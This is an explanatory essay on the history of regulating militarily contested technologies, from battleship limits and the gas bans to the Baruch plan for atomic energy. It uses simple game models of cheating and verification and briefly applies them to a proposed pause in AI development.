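# Regulating technologies that rival states compete over: the historical record

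## What it means for a rule to hold between rivals

Since the end of the nineteenth century, states have tried to write rules for technologies that their rivals were developing at the same time. Early attempts covered battleships and poison gas. Later ones covered atomic energy, machine tools, encryption, engineered microbes, genetically modified crops and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Some rules lasted for decades, some collapsed in the first serious war, and some survived mainly because they required very little of the states that signed them.

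A contested technology is one that rival states believe will affect their relative military or economic power. The belief matters because a government that expects a new weapon to settle the next war will treat a limit on it as a danger, even if the weapon later proves useless. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the extreme case, technologies that could give one state a sudden and large jump in capability over the others. Most contested technologies add to a state's strength more gradually, as a better machine tool does.

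The usual objection to regulating a technology that rival states compete over is that a state that holds back gives an advantage to one that does not. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of rule.

### Domestic rules, reciprocal limits and supplier controls

A domestic rule is one a state imposes on its own industry, whether or not its rivals do the same. The United States, for instance, requires a licence for every commercial nuclear reactor on its soil, regardless of what Russia or China requires.

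A reciprocal limit is one that each rival accepts on condition that the others accept it too. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a class of missiles because the other did.

A supplier control is an agreement in which states that make a technology restrict its sale to others. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to limit what their firms could sell to the Soviet bloc.

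These rules fail in different ways. A domestic rule doesn't need a rival's consent, but a government that fears falling behind can repeal it. A reciprocal limit needs rivals to agree, and it fails when one party cheats or withdraws. A supplier control doesn't need the target's consent, but it can fail if members sell anyway or if producers outside the agreement can supply the target, which is called foreign availability. The objection that rivals will never agree is therefore much stronger against reciprocal limits than against the other two.

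Reciprocal limits are uncommon. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. That count is generous, because it includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

### Why rivals distrust each other's restraint

Many contested technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. An outright ban on such a technology usually means giving up the civilian benefit, and an outsider who sees the technology still does not know what its owner will do with it.

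That uncertainty feeds the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950 (*The Tragedy of Productivity*, 2025), and the classic analysis is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis observes that Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough to do that threatened every state that had a coast or colonies.

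Jervis also found the dilemma in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have wasted their money. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It did not list the option of neither side building, which is the outcome a reciprocal limit is meant to secure.

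To choose that option, each side needs verification, meaning some way to check that the other is obeying the rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) draws on an American assessment from the strategic nuclear arms negotiations, which divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Verification also carries a security risk, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may see military secrets too (the transparency–security trade-off).

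The speed of detection matters because a state may attempt breakout, moving from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. Inspectors who find every violation two years late give no protection against a rival that can break out in one year.

### A model of cheating

A simple game shows precisely how time matters. Two rivals have agreed to a limit, and in each round, which might be a year, each decides whether to keep it. If both keep it, each receives R = 3. If both break it, each receives P = 1. If only one breaks it, that state receives T = 5 and the other receives 0. If the game is played only once, it is the prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

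Repetition can change the answer, because a cheat now has something to lose. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the government is impatient, or if it doubts that the relationship will last. Suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds and that cooperation then ends for good. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones discounted, restraint is worth R. Cheating is worth T for the first k rounds and P afterwards, which averages to T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ. Restraint pays only when

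δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one round and at least 0.79, the cube root of 0.5, if it takes three rounds. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the same condition in continuous time and defines the delay as the time a state needs to detect cheating or to respond to it. In the model, a government that learns of a violation at once but spends three years deciding what to do is equivalent to one that learns of it three years late and responds immediately.

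For a government that discounts the future at about 5 percent a year (δ = 0.95), the inequality holds even if cheating goes unnoticed for thirteen years. Few real agreements look that robust. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the assumption that a state caught cheating falls back to P = 1 and keeps no advantage from its head start.

Suppose the cheat keeps something. Let W be what it receives in each round after discovery. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − W), and the thresholds climb:

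| Rounds before the rival responds | Cheat later receives 1 | Cheat later receives 2 | Cheat later receives 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | no δ below 1 is enough |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | no δ below 1 is enough |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | no δ below 1 is enough |

If undetected cheating wins a lasting position worth at least R per round, the cheat does better during the secret period and no worse afterwards. No threat of later punishment can then deter it, so the rule fails however patient the states are. If the lasting position is worth more than R, patience increases the temptation to cheat, because a patient state puts more weight on the years of dominance. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, reach a similar result in a richer model, in which two countries arm, bargain over a resource and sometimes fight, and the victor sometimes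 has the chance to eliminate the loser. When elimination is permanent, greater patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain. When the loser eventually recovers, cooperation is possible again, though often in cycles interrupted by arming and war.

Catching a cheat before the advantage becomes permanent can still help. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development between two powers, a state that breaks out wins outright unless its rival finds out in time to restart its own programme. Detection need not be near certain. With his illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the same reasoning gives 50 percent. Detection at that rate may deter cheating but provides poor safety, because a state that cheats anyway will succeed half the time.

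### Where the model misleads

Many safety rules don't fit the game's assumption that every state would like to be free of the rule as long as its rival stayed bound by it. A reactor that melts down does its worst damage at home, so a government may want strict licensing whatever its rivals do. Rivalry still weakens such a rule, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Emery-Xu and colleagues include a state's own interest in safety in their model of a technology race. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone, including the winner. In the version where neither state knows its own capability, each still puts some effort into safety, but less when losing to the rival would be worse or when a small lead is more likely to decide the race.

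A state may also prefer joint restraint to successful cheating. This is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if all keep their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that somebody else will. The earlier game becomes a stag hunt if its two highest payoffs are swapped, so that joint restraint brings 5 and successful cheating brings 3. A state should then comply if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will. If the victim of cheating gets −5 instead of 0, the required chance rises to three in four.

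Jervis's argument centres on how vulnerable a state is to being cheated. A state that could survive being cheated once can wait and see, but one that could not will arm at the first ambiguous sign. He gives the American debate over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely tolerate a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that coming second meant near-certain catastrophe. Verification also serves a different purpose in a stag hunt, where it reassures a state that already wants to comply, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has to deter one that does not.

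Outsiders often find it hard to tell which game two rivals are playing, and the rivals themselves may disagree about it. In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson attribute arms races to several patterns of preference, complicated by bluffing, poor intelligence and states' imperfect control over their own forces. R. Harrison Wagner argues in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of international cooperation.

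Both games leave out bargaining. Before states can enforce a treaty, they have to agree on one of many possible treaties. Fearon shows that patience makes a deal easier to enforce but also makes each side readier to hold out for better terms, since the winner will enjoy them for longer. He also finds that, between equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to enforce. With the numbers above, if the gains from restraint split 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3, the state with the smaller share needs a δ of 0.75 instead of 0.5, even when the other side notices cheating after a single round. This is one reason negotiators care so much about parity, which is rough equality between rivals in the capability they are limiting.

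The repeated game is still useful as a diagnostic because it draws attention to how long cheating would go unanswered and what the cheater would keep. Historians can often find evidence on both.

### Four tests

Four questions help judge whether a rule held: did states adopt it, did they obey it, did it change what they would otherwise have done, and did it survive a crisis or a change in the technology? Asking only whether the rule worked is too vague for a century of cases.

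Adoption is the easiest to establish, but the rules that states adopt are not a fair sample of the rules they might have tried. Fearon points out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement. The hardest cases therefore tend to end in failed talks or never reach talks at all, so a list of signed treaties makes regulation look easier than it is.

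Whether states obey a rule is harder to judge, because secret cheating looks like compliance until someone uncovers it. Even real compliance may not show that a treaty changed what states did, since they mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

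It therefore matters how far a rule requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of a treaty. A shallow rule that every state obeys may achieve less than a deep one that some states partly break. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the position when states signed or from the trend in the years before, and they admit that both estimates are crude. Deeper treaties also need stronger threats to sustain them. In their worked example of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can support a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support one deeper than about 37 percent.

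Survival is a separate matter because the conditions that made a rule acceptable change. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis stresses, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years. Shifts in relative power lead states to reopen old bargains. Sometimes a rule becomes harder to change over time because industries and institutions come to depend on it (lock-in). Technical progress can weaken a rule even while everyone complies. In Gan's illustrative calibration of an AI pause, computing power keeps growing while both sides observe the pause, so a secret programme would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months a year after that. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

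## Warships, poison gas and aircraft, 1899–1939

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called for an international peace conference, hoping to limit armaments. The delegates who met at The Hague in 1899 agreed only that restraint would be desirable on the size of armies and military budgets. They went further on weapons that no army yet depended on, adopting declarations against gas shells and bombs dropped from balloons.

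Parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The promise applied only while every state in the war was a party. It did not cover shells that carried both gas and shrapnel, because spreading gas was not their sole object, or gas released from containers on the ground, because no projectile was involved. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened about 6,000 cylinders along seven kilometres of front and let the wind carry some 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the Allied trenches, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, put the toll at 1,000 or more dead and 4,000 injured.

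Better drafting might not have helped. The legal historian Miloš Vec, in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017), stresses the German doctrine of military necessity, which held that an emergency could override the laws of war. Britain and France responded with their own gas, and by 1918 the armies were firing the kind of shells that the delegates of 1899 had meant to ban. The declaration had also lost its legal force by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

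The ban on bombing from the air, which the delegates had limited to five years, expired in September 1905. Governments had readily accepted it when aircraft were useless as weapons, but by the second Hague conference, in 1907, aircraft had improved and governments hesitated to give up a weapon that now looked promising. Schindler and Toman, in their commentary on the *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, note that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. It therefore did not bind Germany when German airships and aeroplanes bombed London. The 1907 conference also extended to aircraft an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, but belligerents could argue about which towns were undefended.

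### The battleship bargain

Naval limits required much larger concessions, because governments measured one another's strength in battleships. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning a new generation of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each navy to give up.

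His proposal, in Harding and Hughes' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), covered 30 American ships, 23 British and 17 Japanese, displacing 1,878,043 tons in total. Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) counted 66 ships, apparently leaving out four that Britain had ordered but not begun. Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, and some were over 80 percent complete.

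Five powers signed a treaty in February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
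| Existing capital ships each could keep at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first three capital-ship totals give the treaty's ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed for scrapping. In return, the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two new ones.

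Navies had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for battle by removing its guns, its fire-control instruments and either its side armour or its engines. They had eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Each power could also convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. Two ships on Hughes's list, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, became carriers and took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

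The treaty provided no inspectors, but the parties had to tell one another the dimensions of each new ship and the date on which they laid its keel. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so espionage could provide much of the remaining verification. A state that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice and could not escape the limits before 31 December 1936, so breakout would be slow and visible.

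### Why the strongest builder accepted a cap

Hughes was offering to stop a race that the United States could probably have won. It had the world's largest economy and the most ambitious building programme, but Congress did not want to pay for as large a navy as the country could afford. Senator William Borah's call for naval talks won overwhelming support in Congress and forced President Harding to invite Britain and Japan, according to John Maurer of the Naval War College in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest).

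Harding lost little by asking. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate foreign relations committee, expected both countries to refuse, in which case they would take the blame and the president could return to Congress with a stronger case for building. Congress might have cancelled some of the ships anyway, so the American sacrifice was probably smaller than the tonnage suggests. Even so, the threat to build worried the British prime minister, David Lloyd George. Britain had long insisted on having the strongest navy, but its economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and he accepted equality with the United States rather than risk losing a race.

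Japan was under greater financial strain. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, had championed the build-up but concluded that the country could not sustain it. As the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, he also saw that accepting a limit on Japan's fleet would secure a limit on the American fleet that threatened it.

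Japanese planners wanted 70 percent of American strength and the Americans offered 60. At 35,000 tons a ship, the American allowance came to 15 battleships and the Japanese allowance to 9. A 70 percent share would have been 367,500 tons, or ten and a half ships, so the two sides were arguing over one and a half battleships. The difference mattered to Japanese officers because they reckoned a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of a Japanese fleet of nine ships, but only 1.43 times the size of one with ten and a half.

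Those margins assume that the United States would send its whole fleet. If it kept five battleships in the Atlantic, the remaining ten would outnumber Japan's nine by only 1.11 to 1. Distance from major bases would weaken them further. In return for accepting 60 percent, Katō won his main concession, a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Hughes lost little by agreeing, since he did not expect Congress to pay for large bases there. Maurer judges that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

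American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams while Katō negotiated. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits them with helping Hughes push Japan to its minimum position. Some of their translations arrived after the press had carried the same news, but even those helped to show which press reports were true.

### Cruisers and the end of the limits

Hughes had also proposed overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty left them out. It limited each such ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies responded by building cruisers up to that size, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them. Japan had a particular reason to build them. Webster explains in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* that Japanese admirals regarded heavy cruisers as "semi-capital" ships that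 could partly make up for the shortage of battleships.

The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and limited the total tonnage of smaller warships for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers in exchange for 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. Its overall limit was 69.75 percent of the American one, only a quarter of a point below the 70 percent it had demanded.

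The ratio's symbolism mattered in Tokyo, where naval officers were divided. The "treaty faction" argued that Japan could not beat American industry even with a fleet 70 percent the size of America's, and that an open race might leave it with a far worse ratio. The "fleet faction" thought Japan could reach 70 percent by competing. The government overruled the Navy General Staff and signed the treaty, and the staff accused it of infringing the military's right of command. The leaders who had agreed to the treaty were losing control of the state. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died the following year. In 1936 rebel soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had also supported restraint.

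Governments also cheated on weight, which was harder to check from outside than the number of ships. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their true displacement, and designed them so that larger guns could replace the 6-inch ones once the limits ended. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but a 1935 agreement with Britain allowed it a fleet of 35 percent of British tonnage. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced about 41,000. The extra 17 percent was useful, but much less dangerous than a secret squadron would have been.

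In December 1934, after failing to win naval equality, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. Britain, the United States and France dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept one on the size of individual ships, which they raised in 1938. Japan began building the *Yamato* class in 1937. At more than 60,000 tons, these were the largest battleships ever built. Japan kept them secret, although they broke no treaty then in force.

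The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the treaty favoured the party willing to leave, because the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. This is partly right, since Japan did get the first use of its new ships. But the limits had bound Japan too, and the notice period gave its rivals two years' warning. Congress also chose not to authorise the United States to build up to its own allowance until 1934, so the treaty was not the only cause of the American shortfall. For about fifteen years the treaty kept capital-ship numbers far below what the three navies had planned, and it failed when Japan's leaders came to want a different balance of power.

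### Gas without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided the old wording about projectiles and banned the use of poisonous gas in war by any method, as well as the use of bacteriological weapons. States could still make and store both, and nobody had a right to inspect them. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others added reservations under which the Protocol did not bind them towards states outside it, and they could use gas against an enemy that used it first. With these reservations, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and each party had good reason to keep a stockpile in case another broke the promise. The United States and Japan signed the Protocol, but Japan did not ratify it until 1970 and the United States did not until 1975.

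Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol by the time Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian troops and civilians with mustard gas in the war of 1935–36. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but they left out oil, and the gas attacks did not persuade League members to add it.

Japan began making gas in secret in 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved the army's use of gas in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, where they might meet Western forces, the army's chief of staff expressly forbade them to use gas. The history quoted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) attributes the difference to fear that Western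 states could retaliate in kind.

Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all held gas during the Second World War, but none used it on the battlefield against the others. In 1918, gas had looked like a permanent part of warfare (NDU Press, 2020). The Protocol alone cannot explain this restraint, because Italy had ratified it and used gas anyway. Gas was used against Ethiopia and China, neither of which could retaliate.

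Fear of retaliation could rest on mistaken beliefs about the enemy. The Allies knew almost nothing about Germany's nerve gas, but Hitler's advisers believed that Britain and the United States had similar weapons. Uncertainty also helped restrain Britain. In July 1944 Winston Churchill pressed his military chiefs to consider using gas against Germany, and they advised against it. The historian Ulf Schmidt suggests that they may have overstated how ready the Allies were for gas warfare, reassuring Churchill that the weapon was available while arguing against using it yet.

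Fear of retaliation does less to explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan. By 1945 Japan had little ability to answer an American gas attack, and the United States had not ratified the Protocol. American planners studied the use of gas in an invasion of the Japanese home islands but found that it would take far more than they had. President Roosevelt had also promised in 1943 not to use gas first. Fear of retaliation therefore looks like the main cause of restraint between well-armed enemies, but military reluctance and practical difficulty mattered too. The law probably made the first use of gas a decision for heads of government, when it might otherwise have become a routine choice for commanders.

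### Airliners and bombers

Negotiators had trouble even defining which aircraft to limit. Hughes had left naval aircraft out of his 1921 proposal because commercial types were so easy to adapt for military use. By the time the World Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932, many people in Britain feared that a fleet of bombers could win a war with a single "knock-out blow" against cities. A French paper, the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), observed that fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Any limit on air forces therefore depended on some control over airlines.

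Deeper disarmament made this problem worse. Suppose one country has 500 bombers and 200 airliners, its rival has 500 bombers and 50 airliners, and each airliner can do the work of a bomber. The first country's advantage is 700 to 550, or about 1.3 to 1. If both scrap their bombers, it becomes 200 to 50, or 4 to 1. Converting the airliners might take only days, far less time than an opponent would need to rebuild an air force. France was thinking of Germany, which had a large national airline even though the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it a military air force.

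André Tardieu, the French war minister, proposed to internationalise civil aviation and create an international police force under the League of Nations. *World police for world peace* (2009) explains that campaigners usually linked the two ideas. If a state seized the airliners on its soil and armed them, somebody would have to stop it. A milder scheme, in a League of Nations paper (1932), would have limited the characteristics of military aircraft and placed under an international regime only those civil aircraft that exceeded the same limits.

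Tardieu's motives were open to doubt. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French archives in support of a contemporary's charge that the plan's designers did not mean to disarm at all. An international force would have protected France against Germany, and if others rejected it, France could blame them and keep its army. This gave other governments a reason to see the plan as a manoeuvre, though it does not make the technical argument wrong.

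Britain took up part of the idea in February 1933, when it asked the conference to study abolishing all military aircraft and placing civil aviation under international control. Objections came at once. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to a newspaper report, *Regulation of Aviation*. The Federation of British Industries protested that it would endanger air routes to the Empire and hold back aircraft manufacture, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Disarmament* (1933). When a member of parliament asked whether Imperial Airways, the national airline, would come under international control, the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, avoided the question, replying that the government first wanted to find out whether effective control was possible (Hansard, 1933).

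Britain then weakened its own case by offering to abolish bombers but asking to keep some for "police purposes" in remote regions, which in practice meant attacking rebellious tribes in the Empire. Another report, *War from Air*, describes the outcry in May 1933, when delegates asked sarcastically why only distant peoples should enjoy such policing. The exception would also have kept bombers, crews and factories available for a European war.

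The main rivals might have settled these quarrels by bargaining if they had agreed on what balance they wanted. France would not give up its superiority over Germany without guarantees that Britain and the United States were unwilling to provide, and Germany demanded equality. Hitler's government left the conference in October 1933 and announced in March 1935 that it had an air force. Three months later a member of parliament asked Anthony Eden, who had warned at Geneva that unregulated air power would bring tragedy, whether he would press to reopen the air proposals. Eden answered that this would serve no useful purpose until the powers had reached an understanding (Hansard, 1935).

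## The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership, 1945–1957

After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, governments again considered international control of a dual-use industry, an idea they had rejected for airliners in the early 1930s. That November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the new weapon and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Two months later the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls.

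The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare for the talks, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and supplied electricity, chaired the group. It also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their plan, published in March 1946, is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

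### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but gave up. As Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, civil and military work share most of their steps. Both begin with uranium ore. A state can then enrich the uranium, raising its share of the isotope U-235, or put it in a reactor to make plutonium. Either product can fuel a power station or a bomb. If states ran these plants on a promise not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each state intended to do with the product.

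Inspection would take an enormous staff. One type of enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as instruments and would see industrial secrets. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a job. They also expected inspectors who did no research of their own to fall behind and be unable to search for factories that used methods they had never heard of. A state that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

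The plan would take the dangerous stages of atomic energy production away from states. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. A uranium mine run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The scheme was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed to be rare. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process.

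States and private firms could carry out the safer activities under licence, including work with medical tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors. The power reactors would burn "denatured" fuel, treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a state would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. But only the dangerous plants could make this fuel, and they would generate about as much power as the safe ones, so the Authority would control roughly half of all atomic power.

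Denaturing was a weak point because, as the consultants admitted, a state could reverse it, though with considerable effort. Less than two weeks after publishing *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the Department of State announced that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had called scientists together to review how much safety denaturing offered.

The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, others would have their own. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, recounts how one planner imagined a breakout. The ruler of "Ruritania" drives out the Authority's staff and seizes a plant, but he needs about a year to make a bomb. Before he can finish, the other members go to war with conventional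 weapons and bomb the plant. Breakout would still be possible under the plan, but it would be slow and obvious.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning was of little use without a punishment. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its monopoly of dangerous work, but allowed "managerial control" as an alternative to ownership. He added a list of offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority, and called for swift and certain penalties.

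Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties against a country that violated the plan. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator, because there would be no time for debate. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

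Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, which they considered unworkable. Punishing a great power would probably mean war, no matter how the Council voted. The United States had also supported the veto when the Charter was drafted, partly because it did not want others to order its forces into action. The Charter already allowed states to defend themselves against armed attack without the Council's consent, and American negotiators suggested that the new treaty could count some preparations for atomic war as such an attack. If other states had accepted that definition, abolishing the veto would have added little.

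Baruch also settled when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Acheson's committee had already pushed in this direction. One member, the engineer Vannevar Bush, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so a sudden handover would leave the Soviets stronger. The consultants agreed that the change had to come in steps, but feared that writing the steps down would look like distrust. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

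### The Soviet reply

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. A committee would meanwhile study how to police the ban and punish violations. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported in a secret cable that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported Baruch's approach, although the Canadian delegate advised against worrying too much about procedure so early.

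Each plan asked the other side to take the first serious risk:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium deposits and takes control of them | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later steps | The United States hands over its plants and gives up its bombs | States agree on inspection and sanctions |
| If the plan collapses halfway | The United States still has bombs, and the Soviet Union has revealed its uranium deposits | The United States has no bombs, and nobody is inspecting the Soviet programme |

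In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts" and said that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet position then softened, at least in public. The historian David Holloway describes the change in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), using papers from Stalin's archive. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

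Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but they refused to let inspectors stay permanently and offered almost no proposals for finding secret plants. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote could not bring the plan into force, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued without progress until November 1949.

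### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Their study covers 1944 to 1951 and draws mainly on American history, because much less is known about Soviet decisions. They find that alarm over the bomb led people to take radical proposals seriously, but that some supporters were tentative or cynical. They conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control.

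The best evidence that no plan could have worked is Stalin's bomb programme. He ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Some forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin had good reason to want his own, and it is hard to separate Soviet determination from the American monopoly as explanations for the failure of international control.

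The American plan did little to change that expectation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The United States never said exactly when the safeguards would be good enough for it to disarm. The ten-to-none vote also suggested that an international Authority might usually side with Washington.

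The Soviet Union also genuinely feared inspection, and the order of the plan's steps made that fear worse. The early uranium survey, with its right of access to any region, could have exposed the Soviet bomb programme while the American stockpile was still intact. Gromyko also objected to international ownership itself, calling it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's economy.

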